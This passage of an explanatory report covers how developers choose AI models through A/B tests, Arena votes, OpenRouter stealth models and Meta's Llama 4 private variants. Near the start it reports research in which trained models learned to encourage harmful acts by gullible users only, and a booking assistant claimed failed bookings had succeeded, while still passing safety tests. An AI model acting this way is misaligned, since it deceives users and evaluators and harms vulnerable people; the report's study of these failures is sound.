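For example, suppose a developer gives a candidate model to 100,000 users and compares them with 100,000 who keep the old model. A month later, 5% of those with the old model say they have become more isolated. The candidate raises that share to 8% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable, and doesn't change it for everyone else.

Across all users, the rate of isolation rises by 0.06 percentage points, which is too small to detect with a margin of error of about 0.19 points. Among the 2,000 vulnerable users in each group, it rises by 3 points with a margin of about 1.5, which is clearly detectable. In a service with 500 million users, the overall rise of 0.06 points would mean 300,000 more isolated people.

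Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that training can produce a model of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a therapy chatbot talked to users tempted by drugs, violence or theft. When only 2% of the users were gullible and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else proper advice. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to say that a failed booking had gone through, because users marked it down for admitting errors and couldn't see the failure.

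The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores without removing much of the harm. The simulation made gullible users easier to identify than they would be in real life, because their background descriptions hinted at their gullibility. Choosing once among finished candidates could hardly teach a model to single out such users, but a model that already did so would pass an A/B test based on average ratings.

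Later work with real users partly supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chat might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with fewer than one conversation in a thousand likely to seriously distort someone's beliefs. In a further analysis of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

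Users apparently gave lower ratings to harmful conversations only once they recognised the harm. Conversations in which people had visibly adopted a false belief still scored above average, while those in which people had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it, scored well below average. The evidence is observational, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

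Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would select answers that take over a user's judgement. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited Claude to do this, and used the model to pick the best answer to each prompt. The chosen answers were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers picked at random. A model of this kind seems less biased towards such answers than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but selecting with it doesn't make them less common.

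Developers could find much of this harm with measures they already understand:

- **Results by subgroup.** The developer has to define the groups before the test, using earlier conversations, because a candidate may change what people disclose. It should also keep the number of groups small. With 20 groups and the usual 5% threshold, it can expect about one false alarm even if the candidate harms nobody.
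- **Delayed surveys.** A question sent a month later, such as whether the advice worked out, gives people time to notice a mistake. Those who have stopped using the product, or are doing worst, may not reply.
- **Long holdouts.** The developer keeps a random share of users on an old model for months and compares them with everyone else. At the pace of GPT-4o's updates, a six-month holdout would have measured the combined effect of two or three. It could reveal a slow drift without identifying the update responsible.

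Developers can also ask users about flattery directly. In tests of a questionnaire called *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, which is a very large difference. Cheng and colleagues' participants were not asked about flattery, and they called the supportive chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. People can apparently recognise flattery when asked about it, but two candidates for release would differ far less than the chatbots in the questionnaire tests.

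### What the law reaches

Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm, and propose that regulators require audits of a model's behaviour before release. For now, OpenAI sets its own standard for release, and Georgetown Law notes that the company has not disclosed which internal benchmarks it uses to decide. In April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the risks its safety framework covers before release.

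The broadest limit is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. A model that did this would be illegal even if it performed well in an A/B test. Ordinary flattery would rarely reach that threshold, and Article 5 does not require developers to test for it.

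California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, regulates the product built around the model. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An operator could do both and still choose its models solely by how often users return.

The US Federal Trade Commission has come closer to addressing how developers choose models, but it has only asked for information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm before and after release. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules that would bar providers of human-like chatbots from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. That wording could plausibly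 cover how a company chooses models, but a company that chooses models to increase daily use can always say that its goal is to be useful.

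## Unnamed models on public arenas and API aggregators

A developer can use an A/B test to learn how its own customers react to a candidate model. It can also put the model on a public site under a code name to see how it does against competitors' models, or with people who have never used the company's products. On Arena, visitors compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. OpenRouter is an *API aggregator*, a service that offers many companies' models through one account and one programming interface (API). Programmers there can use the code-named model for free in their own software.

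### Why developers hide the name

Visitors to a public site ask a wider range of questions than a company's staff and paid testers, including some the company would not have thought of. The developer can also learn from these conversations later. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues tested how useful Arena data is for training. When they raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-like prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain is not evidence about human votes.

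Public sites also allow comparisons that a company would struggle to run itself. OpenAI is unlikely to show half of ChatGPT's users answers from Google's newest model, but Arena can put the two side by side. Hiding the names stops people from voting for a brand. It also keeps a launch secret from competitors and lets the developer drop a bad candidate without embarrassment. The mystery also attracts useful publicity before a launch.

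### From a prompt to a rating

A visitor to Arena's "Battle" mode types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. If a model is unreleased, the site shows its code name. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, and the site draws two new models after every vote.

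Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy since April 2026, describes how a developer tests a *private variant*, a candidate model under a code name. Arena adds the variant under its own label and collects at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws it first. Arena then gives the developer the results privately and removes the variant. If the developer later releases that model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

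A developer may test several variants at once, but they never compete against each other, because every battle includes at least one publicly available model. The developer has to compare them by their results against public models. Simple win rates would be misleading, since one variant may have faced weaker opponents.

Arena solves this with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method for turning paired comparisons into ratings. Each model has a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B is

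P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Software finds the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable. If A is rated 1,400 and B is rated 1,300, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A's chance of winning is therefore 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points would give A a 76% chance, and a lead of 20 points would give it only 53%.

A developer can use the same formula to compare two variants that have not been matched against each other. If one variant beats a public model in 64% of battles and the other beats the same model in 36%, the first is 200 points ahead, and the formula predicts that it would win 76% of battles between the two.

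Ratings from a short test are imprecise. If we ignore ties and treat the opponents' ratings as known, the standard error after n evenly split votes is about 347/√n points. After 1,000 votes it is about 11 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±22 points for one variant and ±30 points for the difference between two variants with 1,000 votes each. If a developer picks one of them for its 20-point lead, that lead may well be due to chance, though Arena says it typically collects more votes than the minimum.

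### What the ratings assume

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number can describe how good an AI model is, whatever people ask it. Suppose a candidate wins 64% of battles about code and 36% of battles about everything else, against the same opponent. The two models tie if half the prompts are about code, but if 70% are, the candidate wins 56% of battles overall and appears 39 points ahead, although neither model has changed. A developer whose customers mostly want help writing letters could easily choose the wrong candidate by relying on this rating.

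The rating method also assumes that a model's rating means the same thing regardless of when people voted and which opponents the model faced. Singh and colleagues argue that retiring models from the site can violate the method's assumptions. For instance, if visitors' questions have become harder since a model left, its rating still reflects the easier ones. Arena reweights votes so that showing some models more often than others does not bias the ratings, but reweighting can't supply votes on new questions for a retired model.

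Finally, visitors have to vote honestly and without knowing the models' names. A visitor who recognises a model's writing style can still vote for a favourite company. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* forbids manipulating the rankings, including with bad-faith or paid votes, but a rule against bad faith is hard to enforce against someone who votes once or twice a day.

### Adjusting for style and length

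People often can't check an answer, so they may prefer one that looks thorough because it is longer or has more headings and lists. Arena extends the Bradley–Terry model to account for such features and calls this *style control*. A typical version estimates the effect of length together with the ratings:

log(P / (1 − P)) = (R_A − R_B) × log(10)/400 + c × (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B).

Here P is the chance that A wins, L is the length of each model's answer, and c measures how much voters favour length. The logarithms are natural. The developer of such a ranking can add similar terms for headings, lists and bold type.

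For example, suppose A and B are equally good apart from length, A writes 600 words where B writes 300, and c is 0.75 (an invented figure). The length term is 0.75 × 300/900, or 0.25, which gives A a 56% chance of winning. Without the adjustment, A would be rated about 43 points above B instead of equal to it.

This correction can also be too large. If A's longer answers are better because they cover something B left out, the regression may attribute part of A's real advantage to length. And it corrects only for the features it measures. A model like HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o that won OpenAI's A/B test, could keep most of its advantage, because an answer can be flattering without extra headings.

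A developer choosing among its own candidates learns the most by using the adjusted and unadjusted ratings together. If a candidate leads only before the adjustment, its lead probably comes from formatting, which the developer could change much more easily than it could release a different model.

### Free models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lists an unreleased model under a code name as a "stealth" model and forwards programmers' requests to it free of charge. The developer runs the model on servers of its choice. Programmers can switch existing software to the new model by changing the model name in the settings.

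OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, updated in September 2026, gives users free access to unnamed models in exchange for their content. OpenRouter may share prompts and answers with the model's developer. If the model's listing states that the developer will train on them, the developer receives and keeps them in full. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a hashed identifier and contractually forbids the developer from identifying users.

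OpenRouter also stores how many tokens each request contains and how long the answer took. Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes text, often short words or parts of words. OpenRouter samples a small number of prompts to sort them by subject for its rankings.

Arena users vote on one pair of answers at a time. Programmers on OpenRouter, by contrast, may leave a model to work on a task for hours, calling software tools hundreds of times, and a single badly formed call can ruin the job. The model's developer can learn from this use where tasks fail, how slowly the model responds and whether the servers can handle the load.

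In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, released a model called Ox Alpha partly to test server capacity. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* reports that the company used the trial to run a cluster of Chinese-made chips under heavy traffic for the first time. Votes on Arena would not have shown whether the chips could handle that traffic.

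Users' own reports can give a developer details to act on, whereas a lost vote on Arena comes without a reason. When Union Alpha, another code-named model, appeared in September 2026, one user complained that it was extremely slow, according to Wallstreetcn's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*. A team ran 157 tests on it, reported 136 passes and found its weaknesses mainly in writing code.

Usage totals are much weaker evidence of quality. In the seven days to 25 August, Ox Alpha processed about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, twice as many as the runner-up, a DeepSeek model. But Ox Alpha was free, and the coding tool OpenCode, which also offered it, had advertised a "near-unlimited" quota. Yicai Global points out that the figures do not include the number of users or successful tasks. A few automated systems can use more tokens than thousands of people, and a long-winded model uses more than a concise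 one doing the same work.

### Confirmed cases

The practice became widely known in late April 2024, when a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Arena. Two more with similar names followed in May. On 13 May, the day GPT-4o launched, OpenAI researcher William Fedus confirmed that the company had been testing a version of it under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". OpenAI very probably made the original "gpt2-chatbot" too, but Fedus did not mention it, so his statement doesn't show which model it was.

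LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, had already published the rules for such tests on 1 March, and Willison (2024) quoted them on 30 April.

The table lists cases in which the developer or the platform later identified the model.

| Code name | Site and date | What it proved to be | Known difference at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot | Arena, May 2024 | A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o | None published |
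| Quasar Alpha, Optimus Alpha | OpenRouter, April 2025 | Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | None published |
| nano-banana | Arena, August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | None published |
| Pony Alpha | OpenRouter, February 2026 | An early version of Z.AI's GLM-5 | None published |
| Ox Alpha | OpenRouter and OpenCode, August 2026 | Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash | Revised chat template |
| Union Alpha | OpenRouter and OpenCode, September 2026 | Pareto, from the company Unbiased | None published |
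| Space Bunny Alpha | OpenRouter, September 2026 | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | None published |

OpenRouter's *Stealth* page lists a newer model, Crouton Alpha, which appeared on 3 November 2026. Programmers put about a trillion tokens through it in the days after its launch, but OpenRouter did not name its maker during that time.

Developers seldom explain what they changed between the test and the release, though Ox Alpha is a partial exception. *Chat template update*, a discussion on the released model's Hugging Face download page, includes a notice that the publisher had revised the chat template, which formats conversations as text for the model. One user replied that the model's reasoning on the company's online service now contained many stray line-break codes, which hadn't happened with Ox Alpha. The notice doesn't establish that the template caused the fault. But people who use a released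 model depend on its surrounding software as well as its weights, so a successful test with one version of that software doesn't guarantee that the model will work as well with the next.

Users try to guess who made an unnamed model before its developer confirms it, with mixed results. In *A free AI model is winning over developers*, Constantin (2026) described the leading theory that Ox Alpha came from Z.AI. A rival analysis of its *tokenizer*, the software that splits text into tokens, pointed to Microsoft. The leading theory was right, and TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) and OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) both record the confirmation. Some users thought Union Alpha's style resembled OpenAI's GPT models, and others thought the model belonged to Z.AI's GLM series, but OpenRouter eventually named a different company.

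Error messages can be better clues to a model's developer than writing style, because they may contain identification numbers or wording that only one company uses. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider*, which discusses the Quasar and Optimus trial, advises companies to check errors for such traces and to expect skilled users to find other clues. On this view, a code name lets a company control when it announces a model, but someone may still identify the model first.

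### Consent and data

Visitors to Arena agree to give the company a permanent, irrevocable licence to their prompts and the models' answers. Arena's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to share both with AI developers, who can use them to evaluate and improve their products.

Arena promises in its FAQ to remove identifying details from any conversation that it publishes or shares with developers to improve their models, but its privacy policy allows it to share personal information with developers and even to publish it. Arena uses software to find and remove such details, and its terms forbid visitors to enter them. Still, it is safer for visitors to rely on the privacy policy than on the FAQ, because the policy is the legal document.

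Arena's privacy policy refers visitors to each developer's own policy for what that developer does with the data. Visitors who are shown a code-named model don't know whose policy to read. They also can't avoid such models in Battle mode. Arena guarantees only that at least 20% of battles will be between publicly available models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Visitors can choose a named model in the site's other modes, but their votes there don't affect the ranking.

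OpenRouter's users have a better chance to refuse, since they select the stealth model themselves and can read the notice on its page. But they may be sending an employer's code or a customer's documents. Under the licence agreement, users guarantee that they have every permission needed to share this material, although OpenRouter may not tell them which company will receive it. Ox Alpha's prompts went to a company based in Beijing. A business whose contracts restrict where its code may go could not have checked this in advance, so its only safe choice was not to use the model.

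The notices have become somewhat more protective of users' prompts. OpenRouter's *New Stealth Model* (2025) announced Cypher Alpha as a model from "Cypher Labs", which it said was a fictional provider, and warned that the model's creator might train on users' prompts. The notices for the four stealth models listed between August and November 2026 rule out training but allow the developer to keep prompts.

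The stealth notices are less clear about why the provider would keep prompts. For ordinary providers, OpenRouter has a category called "Safety Retention", which lets the provider store prompts only to prevent abuse. The stealth notices set no such limit and refer users to the licence agreement, which mainly covers models whose makers do train on prompts. Platforms can also have different terms for the same model. Wallstreetcn reports that OpenCode promised zero data retention for Union Alpha, while OpenRouter's notice allowed the model's provider to keep prompts. The provider may have had a separate arrangement with each platform, but a programmer who had read one notice could easily misjudge how the other service handled prompts.

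### Testing or publicity

Some of these trials look more like advertising than testing. Ox Alpha's free week attracted praise from Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and much speculation about who had made the model. Z.AI revealed that it was the maker on 26 August, six days after the model appeared. Six days is long enough to fix a server fault, but probably not to collect prompts, retrain a model and test the result. Google later used its image model's code name, "Nano Banana", to promote the model.

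An unnamed release can still be both publicity and a test. Z.AI needed heavy traffic to find out whether its chips could serve the model, and offering the model free and unnamed was an effective way to get it. The trial probably had little influence on which weights the company released, but it could have affected the price, the server capacity or the decision to launch on time.

OpenRouter's agreement bars users from publishing "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of a stealth model, which makes the testing less useful to outsiders. The agreement doesn't define "confidential", and people posted their test scores for Union Alpha anyway, within days of the agreement's latest update. If OpenRouter enforced the clause strictly, the public could hear praise for a model without seeing test results.

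Arena defends private testing by arguing that companies try many versions anyway, and that doing so on a public site gives ordinary people a say in which ones go forward. The argument is reasonable, but Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to make their tests convenient. Visitors' influence is also limited, since the developer decides what to do with the results and can withdraw a variant before its rating has settled. Some developers clearly do use Arena to compare many candidates. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and their count started a dispute about whether the ranking was fair.

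## Meta's private arena variants before Llama 4

Meta launched Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 with two downloadable models, Scout and the larger Maverick. The launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertises Maverick's performance for its cost and cites a rating of 1417 on Arena. But that rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that people could not download. The news summary *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version appeared on Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

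### From second place to 32nd

Users soon noticed that Llama 4 behaved very differently on Arena than on other services, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. Interconnects' newsletter article *Llama 4* found the explanation in Meta's announcement and called it "sneaky". mjtsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* quotes a report in The Verge that researchers had found the difference in Meta's fine print.

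Meta had disclosed that the two versions differed, though a reader could easily miss the disclosure. More seriously, the announcement used the experimental version's score to advertise the value for money of the version developers could use.

On 8 April, Arena published more than 2,000 of Llama 4's battles. It said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta had customised the experimental version for human preference and should have made this clearer. Arena added that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy was not what it expected from developers. It also put the downloadable Maverick on the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

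The released Maverick ranked 32nd, but The Decoder cautions that the gaps between models' scores were often tiny, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the model 15th on an index of benchmark results, out of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time of release. It was apparently a respectable model, though not one Arena's voters would have put near the top.

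Meta had deliberately tuned one of the two versions for conversation, and that tuning could account for most of the 30-place fall even if Meta had tested only that one variant. The fall therefore doesn't show how much Meta gained from testing many variants and publishing the best.

### What Meta and its former chief scientist said

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions, that the one on Arena was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls this answer somewhat evasive, but points out that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its version "Experimental". Both points are fair, but they don't explain why Meta advertised one version and released another.

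Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied a more serious accusation, that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, and said Meta would never do that. The Arena episode is not evidence against his denial, because a developer can tune a model to voters' tastes without seeing their questions in advance.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to launch a startup, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, reports that LeCun also said Zuckerberg "basically sidelined" the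 whole generative AI organisation.

LeCun's account is the closest thing to an admission from inside Meta. He had reasons to be harsh, since he had little respect for his new manager and considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. But what he said about swapping models matches what Arena had already established, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that the swapping came to light almost immediately after the launch. He used the plural "benchmarks", which suggests that Meta did this on other tests too, though the published extracts do not name any.

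In the same month, OpenAI released HH, the version of GPT-4o that its users liked best. Meta, by contrast, seems to have chosen one candidate to compete for votes on the leaderboard and a different one for release. People who downloaded Maverick therefore got a model that Arena's visitors liked much less. The released model may still have served them better if the experimental version had traded accuracy or coding skill for charm, but Meta's announcement gives only an Arena result for that version.

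### How the audit identified private variants

At the end of April 2025, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena. It combines records of about 2 million battles with the site's past rankings and covers 243 models from 42 developers. Most of this data didn't help identify private variants, because Arena seems to have removed the variants' battles before releasing it.

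The researchers therefore collected their own sample. Between January and March 2025, they used a program that controlled a web browser to run about 150 battles a day on Arena, 5,864 in all. The program asked each pair of models "Who are you?", sometimes adding that they should give only their name and who trained them. It then asked a question that any two models would answer alike, such as the capital of England, voted for a tie, and recorded the model names that the site then showed. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the program should have had little effect on the rankings.

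Singh and colleagues attributed a code-named model to a developer when its responses consistently named that developer. In March, they also took around 500 samples from Arena's vision leaderboard, which ranks models on questions about images.

| Developer | Private variants on the main board | Further variants on the vision board |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | none found |
| Amazon | 7 | none found |
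| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | none found |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba, StepFun | 1 each | none found |

Meta had 43 private variants across the two boards, and all 27 on the main board were active in March, just before the launch of Llama 4. Google had ten, mostly versions of Gemini. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

A model's answers about its own origin are imperfect evidence. One variant, "kronus", identified itself 73 times as Llama, trained by Meta, but the attribution of "unicorn-engine-4" depends on a single answer. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so another company could also have entered a modified Llama that still named Meta as its developer.

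Other errors could have made the count of 27 too low. Fourteen code-named models never identified their makers. One of them, "anonymous-engine-1", could well have been Meta's, because "anonymous-engine-2" identified itself as Llama. A sample of 150 battles a day could also have missed a variant that Meta withdrew quickly. None of the six factual objections that Arena published to the audit concerned the count. The figure is probably about right, and more likely too low than too high.

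Meta tested heavily even for a company about to launch a model. Developers test most just before a launch, which affects comparisons between companies, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their three months happened to include Meta's preparations for Llama 4. But Google, OpenAI and xAI also put new flagship models on the board in those months, and the crawl found far fewer variants from each of them.

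Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose models compete on Arena, or for its research arm. The other five came from universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The paper discloses these affiliations and traces the project to late 2024, when Cohere noticed that its Aya Expanse model was getting few battles and complained to Arena. During the discussions, Cohere learned that some companies were testing several variants privately. Cohere's own variants in the table were part of the study's experiments.

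So the researchers had a commercial reason to find the ranking unfair. This conflict of interest matters little for the count, because they published every code name and invited developers to correct mistakes. It is a bigger concern with their wording, such as "preferred providers", which implies that Arena chose whom to favour.

### What Meta did with the results

The public does not know how the 27 variants scored or what Meta did with the scores. The later conference version of Singh and colleagues' paper describes a provider that tested 27 private variants and then made one model public in second place. The "03-26" in that model's name is presumably a date within the testing period, but the paper does not establish that the model was one of the 27 or that it scored highest among them.

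Meta could have entered the 27 variants as finished candidates and kept the one with the most votes, or they could have been a series of checkpoints, each improving on the last. Meta could also have used the votes for research, varying the length, tone or layout of responses to learn what visitors prefer, and then trained a new model accordingly. Some variants may belong to families of related models, since seven are called "unicorn-engine" and others are called "inertia", "deep-inertia" and "momentum", but code names are weak evidence of this.

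How far the private variants would undermine a published score depends on how Meta used them. If Meta kept the best of 27 similar candidates, luck probably accounted for some of the winner's score, though Arena and its critics disagree about how much. If the variants were successive checkpoints, the final model may simply have been the best. If they were used for research, the final score could be an accurate measure of what voters like but a poor guide to anything else.

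In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) proposes that any first-place model carry a footnote giving the number of variants its developer tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. Such a footnote for Llama 4 would have answered most of these questions. It would also have done Meta little harm, since the rejected variants had meaningless names and no customers.

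### The value of visitors' questions

A developer that tests a model privately and hosts it on its own servers also receives every prompt people send to it. Developers whose models were hosted by another company could only use public data or ask Arena for up to 20% of the battles involving their models. Each extra variant brings in more prompts. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its intake of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

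Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They base these estimates on each developer's share of battles. Every battle sends the same prompt to two models, often from different companies, so the data one company receives can overlap with another's.

Recent prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including near-copies. The mix of prompts also changes. Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a company with last month's data would know to improve its model's Russian. Visitors' interests also differ from the general public's. One published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that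 mentioned Chaucer.

Singh and colleagues made three versions of a small Cohere model to test the effect of training on Arena data. Each version was trained for the same number of steps, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of its examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, which Arena's team had built from visitors' harder questions.

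| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The total relative gain was 112%. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from raising Arena data to 30% of the training data, so a developer would not need to train mostly on Arena data to benefit.

Arena objects that this test differs from its own and uses no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation among models trained in ordinary ways may not hold for a model trained on the kind of prompt the test uses. Nobody put the three versions on Arena, but if its voters had agreed with GPT-4o, the gain would have equalled about 200 rating points.

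The experiment also had no version trained on real conversations from elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from chat data in general rather than Arena's. A short course of training on conversations would not be expected to teach a model much history or chemistry, so the flat scores on the MMLU knowledge test don't prove the paper's suggestion that the models may have merely learned Arena's habits. Still, the experiment makes it likely that a company with plenty of Arena prompts can train a model to answer such prompts better, which is an advantage over a competitor without them.

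### Arena's defence

Arena says that it treats developers equally, because any of them can submit as many variants as its capacity allows. Large companies submit more because they build more models. It also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is a good answer to the claim that Arena refused smaller companies. But Cohere had learned only by chance that other developers tested models privately, and it then entered several of its variants specifically to study the practice. A university laboratory that has never heard of private testing gains little from being allowed to do it.

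Arena also rejects the phrase "unstated policy", since it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. In the same reply, however, it promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. Under the published rules, developers apparently had to infer or ask whether they could enter 27 such models.

The dispute over open models is largely about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said the true share was 40.9%. In the audit, fully open-source models have a share of 8.9%, and models with downloadable weights but less open terms have another 29.7%. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

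In its first response, Arena said it published only the score of the model that a developer released. Three weeks earlier, its leaderboard had shown a score for a version of Maverick that Meta had not released. Even when the published score is for the released model, the public does not see the scores of the other models the developer chose from. Willison was disappointed that Arena did not address this.

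The Decoder reports Arena's broader argument that it is good if private testing and data help developers suit millions of people's preferences. This would be convincing if votes always tracked the quality of answers. The experimental Maverick is an awkward example for Arena. By the company's own description, Meta had optimised it for human preference, and Arena treated that as a reason to correct the record.

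### The rules in late 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026, contains a rule that would have excluded the experimental Maverick. A developer may have a score on the leaderboard before release only if it publicly commits to making the model available within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, and the developer must keep the model accessible for at least 30 days.

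This strict rule would be harder to enforce for a closed model than for Llama 4. Anyone could download Maverick and compare its answers with those on Arena. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of a model that runs only on the company's servers, and Arena doesn't explain how it would detect a swap. The Arena policy of April 2026 also let developers choose a system prompt for their public models. The October text no longer mentions this option, but doesn't forbid it.

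Private testing has changed less. Arena still publishes no limit on the number of variants, and developers can still keep the scores private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of variants tested at a time, for example at three. For models that are already public, though, Arena won't stop a test once it has begun and will publish the score whatever it is.

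Arena did adopt a weaker safeguard. In spring 2025 it promised to mark a score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. On 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it introduced a "preliminary" tag that is broader than the promise, since it applies even if the developer tested only one variant. But Arena doesn't say how many new votes it requires, and the tag doesn't show how many variants the developer tested.

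Arena has become more open about retiring models. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, while its code listed only 47 as retired. Arena had retired 89% of fully open-source models, 87.8% of other open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, so it retired open models somewhat more often. Since 15 June 2025, it has recorded retired models in a public list, a change announced in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of its rules. Arena still decides which models to retire, and may retire one when a newer version exists or when several companies offer something better and cheaper. It has not adopted the critics' proposal to retire equal shares of open and proprietary models.

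Arena's later rules on sharing data are vaguer than its earlier ones. In its 2025 policy, Arena promised developers up to 20% of the votes on their private variants and promised the public all the votes behind the leaderboard. In its October 2026 policy, Arena says that it shares conversations with developers of unreleased models, without giving a percentage, and that it releases "a fraction" of its data to everyone. A company with many private variants probably still learns more about visitors' questions than a competitor with one. But repeated prompts now help less, because Arena strengthened its filter for duplicates in July 2025. The filter now removes about 10% of votes.

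In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that adjusts for factual accuracy as well as preference, to counter the appeal of pleasing but inaccurate answers. A developer that tuned a model only to please voters would have less to gain on this leaderboard, although the ordinary ranking remains.

Arena also has more at stake financially than it did as a university project. It became a company around the time of the audit and now sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks. By May 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests and evaluated more than 400 public models. If it counts tests as the audit did, Meta's 43 variants could have made up as much as a seventh of the pre-release tests. *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, an analysis by the investment researcher Sacra, infers that the paid work runs on the same system as the public leaderboard, but it offers little direct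 evidence.

A cap on private variants could therefore lose Arena business. But developers pay for its tests partly because the public trusts its ranking, so another scandal like Maverick's would lose it business too. The published policy does not mention paid tests or offer paying customers extra variants. It also doesn't set out who gets priority when developers want more tests than the site can run. If paying customers go first, a small laboratory might wait much longer than Meta for a test, even though both have the same right to one.

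## Why the best score of many overstates the winner

If a developer entered 27 copies of one model on Arena, their scores would differ, because different visitors would judge each copy against different opponents. The top copy's score would be too high, since only luck put it first. When the candidates also differ in quality, the top score usually reflects both quality and luck, and the developer can't tell how much each contributed. Statisticians call this overstatement the *winner's curse*.

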